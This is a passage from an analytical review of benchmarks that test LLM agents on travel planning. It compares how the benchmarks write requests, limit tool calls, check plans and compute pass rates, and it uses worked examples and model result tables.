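| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.67% | 4.00% | 37.79% | 46.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.00% | 1.33% | 41.14% | 52.71% |

Every model did worse with screenshots than with text. GPT-5.2 went from 49 feasible plans to 29, and GPT-5.1 from 25 to 4. The drop in feasible plans is a poor way to compare models, because a model that starts at 8% can drop by at most 8 points. The share of broken constraints avoids this problem, and it rose least for Claude Opus 4.5 (5 points) and most for GPT-5.1 (15 points). How well a model plans from text is therefore a poor guide to how well it plans from web pages.

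Since the tasks and tools stay the same, the gap measures how much worse agents do when they get facts from pictures of web pages instead of prepared text. With pictures, the agent has to read the image correctly and also pick out the relevant facts, which the text setting has already extracted. A third setting that returned the full text of each page would separate these two difficulties. GPT-5.2 wrote the pages and might find its own layouts easier to read, but its 13-point drop in feasible plans, the second largest in the table, gives little sign of such an advantage. All seven models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

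The screenshots also explain only part of the difficulty. Even with text, the best model failed on two-thirds of the tasks.

### Facts in the prompt or behind a tool

Test designers can also remove the search by putting the facts in the prompt, as in NATURAL PLAN. A wrong answer then can't result from a missed search or a badly formed tool call. Such a test is inexpensive to run and measures reasoning about constraints fairly cleanly, but it doesn't test whether an agent knows what to look up.

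When researchers choose which facts to supply, they may also make some of the agent's planning decisions. The version of TravelPlanner without searching also names the destination cities, which Xie and colleagues took from the human-written plans, so the agent no longer has to choose them on trips of five or seven days. GPT-4-Turbo passed every check on 4.4% of requests in this version and 0.6% in the full one, but the difference can't be attributed to searching alone.

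When an agent has to search, small details of the tools affect how hard the test is. A hotel search in TREK returns ten hotels per city unless the agent asks for more, so a hotel can exist without appearing in the list. The prompt includes an instruction to look a place up by name before declaring that it doesn't exist. One of DeepPlanning's nine tools, the search for nearby restaurants, takes coordinates with six decimal places, and Zhang and colleagues count the wrong precision as a form of tool misuse. The search's name in their published prompt also differs slightly from its name in their list of tools. If the running test has the same mismatch, an agent that followed the prompt literally would call a function that doesn't exist.

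### Notebooks

TravelPlanner and TREK both have something called a notebook, but the two work very differently.

When an agent saves a search result in TravelPlanner's notebook, the tool stores the latest result automatically, so the agent doesn't have to summarise it. The notebook therefore tests whether the agent remembers to save each result before moving on. It also makes the records of a run harder to interpret. On seven-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo's notebook contained 0.8 flight searches on average, against four in the reference plans. This count includes only saved results, so it doesn't distinguish searches the agent skipped from those it ran but forgot to save.

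The notebook also saved space in the context window. This mattered more in 2024, when Xie and colleagues required only that a model accept more than 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025, Cheng and colleagues ran open models that accepted 128,000. Saving space is now a weaker reason to use the notebook, and a test that keeps it mostly measures whether agents follow a procedure.

TREK's "lossless notebook" is the whole conversation, which the model receives again at each turn with every tool result kept word for word. The agent can also write notes to itself without penalty, and these stay in the conversation. The agent may overlook a price or copy it wrongly, but it can't lose the price by failing to save it. The test therefore measures how well a model uses a long text it has been given.

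The drawback is the amount of text the model has to read, since it rereads all earlier results at each turn. If an agent makes ten searches, one per turn, and each returns the same amount of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 results' worth of text in total. In TREK, GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task, and Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used about 324,000.

### Limits on steps and calls

Every extra search costs money, and an agent that gets stuck could go on searching forever, so the makers set a limit. The limits vary widely, partly because they count different things:

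| Test set | Limit | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues | 30 | Steps |
| TREK, Qi and colleagues | 15 | Searches and the submission of the plan; travel-time queries and notes are free |
| DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues | 400 | All tool calls |

TravelPlanner also stops an agent early if it fails three times in a row or keeps repeating an action.

TREK's limit of 15 calls can be very tight. By TREK's own count, a round trip through three cities with a hire car takes at least 14 calls: four flight searches, three searches each for hotels, attractions and cars, and one submission. The agent can name several cities in one hotel, attraction or car search, which may free some calls for repeat searches. Otherwise it has to get nearly every search right the first time.

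DeepPlanning allows a very different way of working. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, made about 224 calls per task and got the best score. It mostly worked step by step, while GPT-5.1 bundled many calls into each turn, took about a tenth as many turns and scored lower. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 73 calls in 12.5 turns. TREK's limit would stop this repeated checking long before the end, even if the agent bundled its calls.

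In DeepPlanning, models that made more calls generally scored higher. This doesn't prove that a higher limit raises scores, because stronger models may be more inclined to check their work. Running one model under several limits would show whether the limit itself affects scores. A low score under a tight limit, such as 15 calls, may mean that an agent can't plan the trip or only that it needs more calls.

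## Writing requests and setting their difficulty

Tasks in the same sandbox can be easy or very hard, depending on what the traveller asks for. Almost any hotel in town may satisfy one request, while only one itinerary may satisfy another. Test makers have written requests in four main ways, and they have mostly had to choose between controlling the difficulty and making the requests sound like those of real travellers.

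### Four ways to write a request

For each TravelPlanner request, Xie and colleagues picked a departure city, a destination and dates at random, then set the length of the trip and the number of demands. A three-day trip goes to one city, a five-day trip to two cities in one state, and a seven-day trip to three. At the easy level, one person travels on a budget. At the medium level, the request is for a group of two to eight and adds one demand about cuisine, room type or house rules. The hard level adds three demands to the budget, which can also include a ban on flying or driving. GPT-4 then wrote the request from these details. The Colorado party's request, with seven days and three demands besides the budget, comes from the hardest of the nine combinations of length and level.

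Neighbouring cells in the grid differ in more than one respect. Longer trips also include more cities, and medium requests have both more travellers and one more requirement than easy ones. If an agent does worse on medium requests, the cause might be the requirement for Italian food or the arithmetic of booking rooms for six people.

For DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues built up each task from a bare trip and wrote the request last:

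1. They take a departure city, a destination and a date from the database.
2. They add personal constraints from a prepared pool, such as a flight after 07:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby.
3. They add obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching, such as a closed museum.
4. A program adjusts the competing records until exactly one best plan remains.
5. A language model turns the constraints into a conversational request, and human experts correct anything unnatural or ambiguous.

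The fourth step is easier than it sounds when a constraint requires the best of something. If the traveller wants the highest-rated restaurant nearby, changing one rating can leave only one answer.

Qi and colleagues generated TREK's requests with a script that fills sentence templates with cities, prices and types of traveller from the database. The exact requirements of each request are therefore known, but the wording can be odd. One request is for an expedition from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France "for disabled traveler, foodie, and photography". Qi and colleagues suggest that a language model could reword such requests without changing the constraints.

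For ChinaTravel, Shao and colleagues began with synthetic requests, then collected requests from people. They gathered more than 250 through questionnaires, kept 154, and later collected another 1,000 through a survey platform. These 1,000 covered 100 combinations of constraint types, compared with 15 for the synthetic requests.

People also tended not to use the database's categories. A parent who says their children can't eat spicy food rules out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants without naming either cuisine. In the 1,000 requests, 78.4% of the formal constraints contained something a reader had to infer in this way, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner.

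A program can check a plan against a person's request only after someone translates the request into formal constraints, and the translation can lose some of the meaning. In one request, two people going from Nanjing to Wuhan wanted to see historical areas and try the specialities that residents often eat. The formal version requires at least one historic site and at least one restaurant serving Hubei food, so a plan with one monument and a Hubei restaurant for tourists would pass.

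### Control against realism

Requests from people were harder. Shao and colleagues' method uses a language model to translate each request into formal constraints, then uses a search program to build the plan. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, it produced fully valid plans for 52.6% of the easy synthetic requests, 37.0% of the first 154 human requests and 23.3% of the later 1,000.

Mistranslation doesn't explain this gap, which widened from about 16 points to 29 when the researchers supplied the correct formal constraints. With those constraints, the method succeeded on 74.0% of the easy synthetic requests but only 45.4% of the 154 human ones. The human requests probably asked for more, since an easy synthetic request has just one constraint beyond basics such as the cities and dates. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

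Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic requests may differ from those of real users. Synthetic requests are still better for finding out what makes a task hard, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Human requests give a better estimate of how well an agent would serve the public, which a score on easy synthetic requests is likely to overstate.

### Showing that a request can be met

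We can learn little from a failure if no plan could have passed, so test makers try to show that every task has a solution, except those they made impossible on purpose.

Xie and colleagues had graduate students write plans by hand to show that the tasks could be solved. The 1,225 plans took roughly 245 hours to write and cost $980, or $0.80 each. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks to be solvable, and human experts confirmed that each had a reachable solution.

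Qi and colleagues used a program to find a valid plan and price it, then ran the finished task through the checker and discarded the task if the result differed from what they intended. Shao and colleagues used a search program to confirm that each synthetic request had at least one solution. They describe the checks on the 1,000 human requests only as "analogous quality control", so the guarantee that those requests can be solved may be weaker.

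All these methods prove only that some plan satisfies the checker. The Colorado plan satisfied it despite including a drive of more than 19 hours on the first day. Qi and colleagues tested whether their reference plans also made sense to people by asking ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry to rate them for realism and practicality. Each person rated 50 plans, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. Qi and colleagues revised plans that received low ratings or that the raters disagreed on.

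An agent may also be unable to find a valid plan within the test's limit of 15 calls. TREK's reference plans come with no record of the searches needed to find them, so they don't show that this limit is sufficient. Qi and colleagues attribute every shortfall from a perfect score to the agent, but they count the harness, including its call limit, as part of the agent. A model that fails with 15 calls might therefore succeed with 30.

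### Tightening the budget

A budget makes a task harder only if it rules out plans that the other constraints allow. Xie and colleagues were concerned that their first budgets ruled out too few plans, so they reset each one using the cost of the human-written plan.

The new budgets can still be loose, because the students had to write a valid plan, not necessarily a cheap one. If a student chose a $200 room where an $80 room would have met the requirements, the budget includes the extra $120 a night. The slack therefore varies from task to task, and a reader can't tell from the request how much there is.

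Qi and colleagues measured the slack directly. Their program finds the cheapest plan meeting the constraints, using the same prices and rules as the checker. It then sets the budget by multiplying that plan's cost by a random factor, between 1.02 and 1.10 for the 267 tasks with tight budgets and between 1.35 and 1.80 for the 266 with loose ones. If the cheapest valid plan costs $2,000, a tight budget is $2,040 to $2,200 and a loose one is $2,700 to $3,600.

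In the worked day with the tower, museum and gallery, the cheapest valid plan costs €156 and the timetable allows 14 mixes of taxi and bus. A tight budget would be between about €159 and €172, which keeps three or nine of the 14 within budget. A loose budget would be at least €210, which allows them all. Percentage slack is a better measure than the budget itself, but it doesn't show how many plans remain. On a longer trip with hundreds of hotels, even a tight budget might leave thousands.

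### Blocking entry times

*WorldTravel* tightens the timetable instead of a budget. It takes a valid itinerary and, around it, blocks entry times, reduces the number of tickets and restricts visit lengths. In the most tightly coupled tasks, it adds restrictions until only the original itinerary works. Different batches of tasks use different dates so that edits for one batch don't spoil another.

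One edit can rule out many of the possible plans. If the tower in the worked day let visitors stay past closing time, the travellers could see the three places in any of three orders. If the tower's booking page then offered only the 10:00 entry, they would have to start at the tower, and only one order would remain.

A task with a single solution is hard to pass by luck, but one mistake by its makers can make it impossible. A task with 50 valid plans would probably still be solvable after the same mistake. An ambiguous instruction can do similar damage. *WorldTravel* guards against these problems with three checks: the task's writer reviews it, a second person solves it independently, and an outside reviewer examines both the task and the answer.

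They also ran three models on draft tasks to filter out "edge cases", a term they don't define. Two of those models, Doubao 1.8 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in the published results. If the filter removed tasks that these two models could easily solve, it lowered their scores.

### Longer trips

In 2024, the clearest evidence that trips with more cities are harder to plan came from NATURAL PLAN, which supplies flight connections in the prompt. Qi and colleagues report that every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

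DeepPlanning shows a similar pattern with newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast on trips of two to seven days, and scores fell as the trips got longer. These composite scores average a mark for common sense and one for the traveller's personal demands. Full-plan pass rates would have shown little of the decline for two of the three models, because GLM-4.7 passed only 0.4% of the travel tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2.7%.

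The scoring method alone would produce some of this decline. The commonsense mark has eight parts, and a plan earns each part only if the whole trip is free of that kind of error. An agent that avoids timing errors on 95% of days, regardless of trip length, would earn the timing mark on about 90% of two-day trips but only 70% of seven-day trips. Zhang and colleagues argue that longer trips also create more interacting constraints and let early mistakes spread. That is plausible, but a falling score doesn't prove it. An error rate per day would show whether the later days are harder to plan.

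Their shopping tasks come closer to testing the effect of coupling. The higher levels add constraints that span several items, such as price ranges and coupon timing, and the share of fully correct baskets falls from the first level to the third.

### More constraints

*WorldTravel* provides the most detailed difficulty curve. It groups tasks by their number of hard constraints and averages the models' results in the text setting. The last column below gives the rate at which a model would meet each constraint if all constraints were equally hard and independent. For example, a 36.3% success rate on tasks with six or seven constraints would mean meeting each one about 86% of the time.

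| Hard constraints | Average feasibility | Expected if only the count mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 19% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | 14% |

Some decline is inevitable because each added constraint is another chance to fail. The actual decline is much steeper than this alone would explain, which suggests that tasks with ten or more constraints also differ in some other way. Their constraints may be individually harder or may interact more.

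Fixed entry times seem to be the most likely source of difficulty. Averaged over seven models working from text, plans met the entry-time and opening-hour constraints in 27% of tasks, compared with 40% for arriving early enough and 42% for staying long enough. Five of the seven models did worst on entry times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.8 Pro did very slightly worse on arriving early. Entry times leave no margin, so starting a visit 20 minutes late makes it invalid, whereas staying 20 minutes too long may not.

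Tasks with many entry times were nevertheless not harder overall. *WorldTravel*'s makers picked out the 30 tasks with the most, five each, and ran five models on them:

| Model | Feasible plans, all 150 tasks | Feasible plans, 30 tasks with five entry times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 36.67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 13.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 16.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.00% | 10.00% |
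| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.67% | 13.33% |

Three models did better on the 30 tasks and two did worse, and the averages are almost the same, at 17% and 18%. One task out of 30 is worth more than three points, so none of these differences means much. Still, if entry times were a good measure of coupling, and coupling were the main source of difficulty, these tasks should have been clearly harder. A likely explanation is that a fixed time also removes choices. If the museum has only one available slot, an agent that reads the page can't choose the wrong one.

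The constraint count also depends on things that have little to do with coupling. The Berlin family's task has 12 hard constraints: four entry times, five minimum visit lengths and three arrival buffers. Another task, for two couples in Vienna, has nine: three entry times, five minimum visit lengths and one arrival buffer. Both involve five visits, and two of Berlin's three extra constraints are instructions to arrive 15 minutes early. A model that often omits arrival buffers would do badly on tasks like Berlin's, however well it planned the rest of the day. GPT-5.2's plans had travellers arrive early enough in 75% of tasks, compared with 49% for the next-best model, which may be one reason for GPT-5.2's lead.

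The constraint count is therefore best read as a rough stand-in for several kinds of difficulty, including the number of arrival buffers. This would be fairly easy to test, because *WorldTravel* produced many of its tasks by varying the travellers, tickets or restaurants in a shared core scenario. Adding one constraint at a time to the same scenario would show when models start to fail. The shared scenarios also make the curve less reliable, because a few unusually hard ones could lower a whole group's scores.

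### Is ten constraints a limit?

*WorldTravel* describes 10 constraints as a threshold beyond which models' planning fails, but its results vary considerably by model. With 10 or 11 constraints, GPT-5.2 still produced feasible plans for 13.5% of tasks, while GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-A235B produced none. With up to nine constraints, GPT-5.2's rate stayed above 40%.

All ten models are from 2025, so the threshold describes that generation. Newer models may handle more constraints before failing, or decline more gradually, but only rerunning the test on them would show which.

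The number ten also means little outside this test, because each test counts constraints differently. *WorldTravel*'s average of more than 15 per task includes prices and hotel choices, which don't affect feasibility, while its comparison table lists about three for TravelPlanner, leaving out the eight commonsense rules. TREK's requests average 9.9 constraints, but six of these appear in every request: the number of travellers, the budget, the number of days and three flight requirements. GPT-5.6 fully satisfied 46.2% of TREK's solvable requests, so a model can often satisfy about ten constraints when they are counted this way.

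### How well people do

*WorldTravel* reports a human baseline to show that its tasks are reasonable. Five people with graduate-level education attempted a sample of 30 tasks. Their plans were feasible 77.86% of the time and broke 6.48% of hard constraints on average. On the full set, GPT-5.2, the best model, produced feasible plans 32.67% of the time and broke 21.92% of hard constraints on average. People and GPT-5.2 scored about the same at working out prices and choosing hotels, with 84.76% and 85.34% on their respective feasible plans.

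The human figure is approximate. It is presumably an average over several people's attempts, since solving 23 of the 30 tasks would give 76.67% and solving 24 would give 80%. With so few tasks, chance could move the figure by about 15 points in either direction. People would still be far ahead of the 2025 models, unless the sample was much easier than the full set.

Five graduates also can't represent travellers in general. People who book trips often might do better, and people in a hurry worse. The figure doesn't explain why the graduates failed more than a fifth of the time. Some of those failures were probably slips, such as a forgotten arrival buffer. Others may come from disputable answers, which would keep even a perfect planner below 100%. For example, the required length of a visit depends on the traveller's wishes, and two careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether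 a family wants two hours in a museum or four.

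## Checking and scoring a plan

A plan's score depends on the checker as well as on the plan. The checker turns a written itinerary into data, compares each entry with the sandbox and combines the results into a number. A mistake at any of these stages can make a good plan fail or a bad one pass.

### Checking a trip to Nanjing

Zhang and colleagues publish a sample DeepPlanning itinerary in which three people go from Hefei to Nanjing for two days and celebrate a birthday. The table below leaves out waiting times and gives the total costs for all three travelers in yuan.

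| Day and time | Activity | Taxi there | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 06:19–07:14 | Train to Nanjing | None | 201 |
| 1, 07:56–08:30 | Hotel check-in, two rooms | 31 | 882 |
| 1, 08:42–10:30 | City wall | 29 | 90 |
| 1, 10:38–12:00 | Deji Plaza | 22 | 0 |
| 1, 12:05–13:15 | Lunch | On foot | 297 |
| 1, 13:23–17:00 | Laomendong area | 21 | 0 |
| 1, 17:00–18:30 | Birthday dinner | No journey listed | 882 |
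| 2, 09:00–12:30 | Nanjing Museum | 21 | 0 |
| 2, 12:35–13:45 | Lunch | On foot | 159 |
| 2, 13:57–16:00 | Lion Bridge Pedestrian Street | 29 | 0 |
| 2, 17:48–18:39 | Train to Hefei | 58 | 201 |
| Total | | 211 | 2,712 |

The agent writes one activity per line in a set format, and a language model, Qwen-Plus, converts the lines into structured data. The first line, for example, becomes a record of a train with its number, two stations and a price. Ordinary code then checks the plan on 21 points in eight areas and tests whether it meets the traveller's own demands.

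The code looks up every train, hotel, restaurant and sight in the sandbox. Names must match exactly, so an agent that writes "Temple of Heaven" for "Temple of Heaven Park" fails, even though any traveller would understand the name. Other tests are more lenient. TREK (Qi and colleagues) ignores capital letters but requires the right city, and VeriTrip (Xu and colleagues) accepts similar names but requires exact times and numbers. Looser matching can accept the wrong branch of a restaurant, which is a risk for both lunches in Nanjing because they are at named branches.

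The next checks cover times and places. Activities may not overlap or leave gaps. Visits must fall within opening hours and last between the recorded minimum and maximum times, and meals must last one to two hours. In the Nanjing plan, meals last 70 or 90 minutes, and the party reaches the museum at 08:37 and waits for it to open at 09:00.

The plan is missing one journey, however. It goes straight from Laomendong to a teahouse for dinner, but DeepPlanning's rules require a transport entry whenever an activity starts somewhere other than where the last one ended. The plan should therefore fail, unless the teahouse is in the same area or the code is more lenient than the written rule. Zhang and colleagues present the plan as an example of output and don't give its score.

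Last, the code recomputes the costs:

- transport: 402 for the trains and 211 for seven taxi rides, or 613
- hotel: 441 × 2 rooms × 1 night = 882
- meals: (99 + 294 + 53) × 3 people = 1,338
- tickets: 30 × 3 people = 90

These add up to 2,923, the total in the plan. If the party needed a taxi to dinner, the true cost would be higher. DeepPlanning checks the addition separately from the budget, so a plan within budget can still fail because of an arithmetic error. TREK uses the prices in its database and ignores those the agent writes down, so an agent can round a fare without penalty but can't get under the budget by understating one.

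### What the tests check

The tests differ most in how they treat time and money. The comparison below includes a test from *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) that grades a plan's quality as well as its compliance with the request.

| Test | Opening hours | Length of visits | Journeys | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Not checked | Not checked | Means of transport, but not driving time | Total within budget |
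| DeepPlanning | Hours and closing days | Recorded minimum and maximum | No overlaps; reasonable transfer times | Correct sums; total within budget |
| *WorldTravel* | Hours and entry times | Minimum for the place and traveller | Travel time plus arrival buffer | Prices, which don't affect feasibility |
| TREK | Hours | Recorded minimum or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter | Minimum travel time | Total within budget |
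| VeriTrip | No planning rule | Compared with official recommendations | At most 35% of a full day's activity time spent commuting | Up to 10% over budget allowed |
| TravelEval | Share of visits outside hours | Recommended range | Missed connections; route length | Total within budget; size of arithmetic errors |

A plan that visits a museum on the day it closes can therefore pass TravelPlanner and fail DeepPlanning.

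Xu and colleagues describe VeriTrip's budget rule in two incompatible ways. Their list of constraints allows a 10% overrun, but their sample code multiplies a $2,000 budget by 1.5. A $2,900 trip would fail the first rule and pass the second. The code also counts only transport, hotels and tickets. Meals make up 46% of the cost of the Nanjing trip, so leaving them out would make the budget much easier to meet.

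TREK's 60-minute rule is a compromise too. Qi and colleagues found that 26% of the timed visits in their own reference plans would fail if they enforced the full recorded minimum, so they relaxed the rule. Every reference plan now gets full marks, partly because they fitted the rule to the plans. The prompt still includes an instruction that a visit's length should match the recorded one. An agent that follows it may run out of time on a day that would have passed the check with shorter visits.

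Checkers also need rules for missing information. Otherwise, an agent could avoid timing errors by leaving out the times. TREK counts a visit without a readable start time as a violation. It also divides the number of acceptable visits by at least the number of cities where the travelers sleep, so an agent can't get full marks by scheduling almost nothing.

### Per-constraint and full-plan pass rates

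Two formulas turn the individual checks into scores:

- per-constraint pass rate = checks passed ÷ checks applied, both counted over all plans
- full-plan pass rate = plans that pass every check ÷ all tasks

Xie and colleagues report micro and macro pass rates, calculated separately for commonsense checks and hard constraints. The micro rate is the share of individual checks passed across all plans, and the macro rate is the share of plans that pass every check of that type.

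The pass rate on individual checks can be much higher than the share of plans that pass every check. If a plan faces k independent checks and passes each with probability p, it passes them all with probability pᵏ. TravelPlanner has 13 kinds of check, though no request uses them all. With 13 checks, a 95% pass rate on each would make 0.95¹³, or 51%, of plans fully correct, and a 99% pass rate would make 88% fully correct.

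Without the assumption that checks fail independently, a 95% per-constraint pass rate is compatible with any full-plan pass rate between 35% and 95%. With 13 checks per plan, an average of 0.65 checks fail. The full-plan rate is lowest when no plan fails more than one check, and highest when every failing plan fails all 13.

Real failures aren't independent, because one mistake often breaks several rules. If the Nanjing party took a train three hours later, they would miss the city wall and perhaps lunch. An invented hotel fails the existence check and may also make the total cost wrong. Such mistakes concentrate failures in fewer plans, which makes the full-plan rate higher than it would be if failures were independent. Other constraints conflict. A cheap room helps with the budget but may break a room rule, so an agent can fail one check because it passed another. That spreads failures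 over more plans and lowers the full-plan rate.

TravelPlanner's greedy program passed 72.0% of the commonsense checks on the test set, but its failures were spread so widely that every plan broke at least one commonsense rule. With the data supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints and 44.3% of the hard constraints, but only 4.4% of its plans met all of them.

Newer results from DeepPlanning show the opposite pattern. On the benchmark's website, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 earned 86.1% of the commonsense marks and met every personal demand in 80.3% of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on both, at 88.5% and 83.3%, but 35.0% of its plans were fully correct, compared with 61.5% of Claude's.

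Claude produced more fully correct plans than GPT-5.2 because its errors were concentrated in fewer plans. It lost 13.9% of the eight commonsense marks, or 1.1 marks per plan on average. At most 38.5% of its plans lost any, so those plans lost at least 2.9 marks each on average. GPT-5.2 lost 0.9 commonsense marks per plan. Of its plans, 65.0% weren't fully correct and only 16.7% failed a personal demand, so at least 48.3% must have lost a commonsense mark. Those plans therefore lost at most 1.9 marks each on average. A reader who saw only the two component scores would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 produced more fully correct plans.

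A pass rate also depends on whether it includes tasks for which the agent delivered no plan. On VeriTrip's simple tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 delivered a readable plan 69.23% of the time and passed 89.42% of the planning checks. The second figure must cover only delivered plans, because it is higher than the first. Counting each missing plan as failing every check would lower it to about 62%.

### Is all-or-nothing scoring fair?

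Under a full-plan pass rate, a plan with one small fault counts the same as a plan with twenty serious ones. If an itinerary for Nanjing leaves out the journey to dinner, a traveller could add it in a minute, and would probably prefer that itinerary to none. ByteDance's Seed 1.8 model averaged a composite score of 50.1 out of 100 on DeepPlanning's travel tasks, but its full-plan pass rate was zero, which doesn't reflect whatever was useful in those plans.

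Some faults ruin a trip on their own. The Nanjing plan names 11 items: two trains, a hotel, three restaurants and five sights. If the agent had invented the train home, 10 of the 11 items would still be real and a proportional score would be 91%, but the travellers would be stranded. Qi and colleagues reject proportional scoring of invented items for this reason, and one invented item fails the whole plan in TREK.

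That reply is convincing for a missing train, but much less so for a repeated restaurant or a wrong sum in the cost summary. All-or-nothing scoring works best when the list contains only faults that would stop the trip. Several tests also include faults that wouldn't, though *WorldTravel* comes closer by treating prices separately.

A checker can also grade a fault by its size. TREK scores a plan that exceeds its budget by a fraction x as e^(−4x):

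| Overspend | Budget score |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.14 |

These partial marks help show where a plan goes wrong, but a plan still needs 1.0 on every dimension to count as fully correct. Qi and colleagues lowered the requirement to 0.95 to test whether this strictness matters, and concluded that the change made little difference. The results of 13 of the 15 models stayed the same, and those of the other two changed by one task each.

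TREK's test is too narrow to answer the objection, because a threshold of 0.95 allows an overspend of only about 1.3%, or $26 on a $2,000 budget. The opening-hours score is a fraction of visits, so a single visit outside opening hours still fails any plan with fewer than 20 visits. Several other dimensions can only score 0 or 1. VeriTrip's 10% budget tolerance would correspond to a threshold of 0.67, and TREK's result at that level might be quite different. Counting the plans that a single edit would repair would answer the objection more directly.

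TREK also calculates an overall score from four all-or-nothing categories: satisfying the request, naming only real items, timing, and handling impossible requests. It multiplies the four pass rates and takes the fourth root, so a very low rate in one category sharply lowers the score. DeepSeek V3.2's rates were 30.2%, 94.6%, 14.1% and 91.0%, which give 43.7% by TREK's method and 57.5% by an ordinary average. The choice of method has little effect on the models' overall ranking, but it prevents a high rate for naming real items from masking a low rate for timing.

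### Other ways to judge a plan

TravelPlanner's scripts cover a fixed list of demands, so a new kind of demand needs new code. ChinaTravel's formal language avoids this by building constraints out of smaller parts. For example, a 1,000-yuan limit on meals becomes an expression that adds up the meal prices in a plan and compares the total with 1,000. The same program can evaluate many such expressions, and it gives the same result whenever it repeats a check on the same plan. That result still depends on how accurately the request was translated into the formal language.

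Exact match is a simpler method that compares the agent's answer with a stored one. NATURAL PLAN uses it, which works because each of its trips has only one solution. DeepPlanning uses it for shopping tasks, comparing the agent's basket with a stored basket. If a task has a second valid answer or the stored answer is wrong, exact match marks a correct response as incorrect.

Neither method measures how good a valid plan is. Chen and colleagues describe two plans that meet the same strict constraints, though one zigzags across the city. TravelEval therefore simulates the whole trip and computes 22 measures of accuracy, compliance, time, space, cost and usefulness. It uses real road distances and accounts for how each day affects the next, since the choice of hotel changes the next morning's journey.

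The simulation also adds queues, using the formula:

queueing time = base time for the type of sight × date factor × time-of-day factor

With made-up values, a 20-minute queue multiplied by 1.5 for a holiday and 1.2 for a busy hour would take 36 minutes. The Nanjing party would then enter the museum at 09:36 and have 2 hours 54 minutes inside, instead of the three and a half hours a rule checker counts. They would still make lunch. The Berlin family has a tighter day, and the same queue at the bunker would make them late for the cathedral.

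Quality measures provide information that a pass rate doesn't. When Chen and colleagues tested Claude Code, a tool-using agent, 57% of its plans stayed within budget and about 2% of its visits fell outside opening hours. Its routes were also 28% longer than the best ones, a fault that no pass-or-fail rule in the other tests would catch directly.

The drawback is that someone has to decide how much each measure matters. Chen and colleagues wrote two conventional planning programs for comparison. The one that aimed for the best experience kept to the budget 63% of the time. The one that put the constraints first did so 92% of the time, but did worse on the measures of experience. Which program is better depends on the traveller. Whether a higher score on a single measure is better also depends on the traveller. TravelEval rewards time spent at sights, but some people prefer to spend their holiday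 in cafés.

A language model can judge qualities that no rule covers, such as whether the advice is clear. Cheng and colleagues' TravelBench needs a model judge because it grades conversations. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that such judges score long answers and their own output higher, and that the order of the candidates affects their verdicts. The verdicts also vary between prompts and runs. Xu and colleagues add that model judges often miss unfounded claims in long reports. A lookup takes less computation and is more reliable for checking facts such as a departure time.

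Human ratings would show whether any of these scores reflect what travellers value. Qi and colleagues collected ratings only for their reference plans and leave rating the agents' plans to future work. A higher TREK score means that more plans obey TREK's rules, but nobody has yet tested whether people would prefer those plans.

### Errors in parsers and answer keys

A model that parses plans can introduce errors before any rule is applied. It might drop a line, which makes a complete plan look incomplete, or correct a wrong name, which hides a mistake in the plan. TravelPlanner used GPT-4-Turbo for this step, so its scores depend on a model even though scripts apply the rules.

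DeepPlanning's published parsing prompt contains an error. It instructs Qwen-Plus to convert plans without changing anything, but its worked example does not follow this instruction. The input is a trip from Hangzhou to Beijing with a night at the Jinlin Hotel for 694 yuan. In the output's header, the trip starts in Shanghai and the hotel is the Wangfujing Mandarin Oriental at 1,000 yuan. The activities below the header are copied correctly. A good parser would probably ignore the mismatch, but one that imitated it would put the wrong hotel in some plans and cause them to fail. Checking a sample of parsed plans by hand would show how often this happens, if at all.

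TREK and VeriTrip avoid the problem by requiring structured output from the agent, but this means that formatting mistakes count as planning failures. VeriTrip doesn't assess output that it can't parse, and between 31% and 45% of plans for its simple tasks failed at this stage, depending on the model.

Scoring rules can also be wrong. An early version of TREK's travel-time rule required more time for a journey of 300 km than for longer ones. A plan could pass by leaving the same gap between all activities, regardless of distance. Qi and colleagues replaced the rule with one in which the required time never falls as distance grows.

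Errors in answer keys can move scores a long way. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues released version 1.1 of DeepPlanning, which changed several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers to others. The share of fully correct baskets then changed as follows:

| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 54.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 45.0% | 51.4% |
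| GPT-5, high reasoning | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without thinking | 10.6% | 38.0% |

The tasks changed along with the answers, so we can't tell how much of DeepSeek's 27-point rise came from the corrections. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The travel scores stayed the same.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect checker, a pass rate is only an estimate of an agent's ability, because a test has a limited number of tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

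| Result | Tasks | Full-plan pass rate | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on *WorldTravel*, text | 150 | 32.7% | ±7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 on TREK, solvable tasks | 533 | 46.2% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 on DeepPlanning, travel | 120 | 35.0% | up to ±8.5 |
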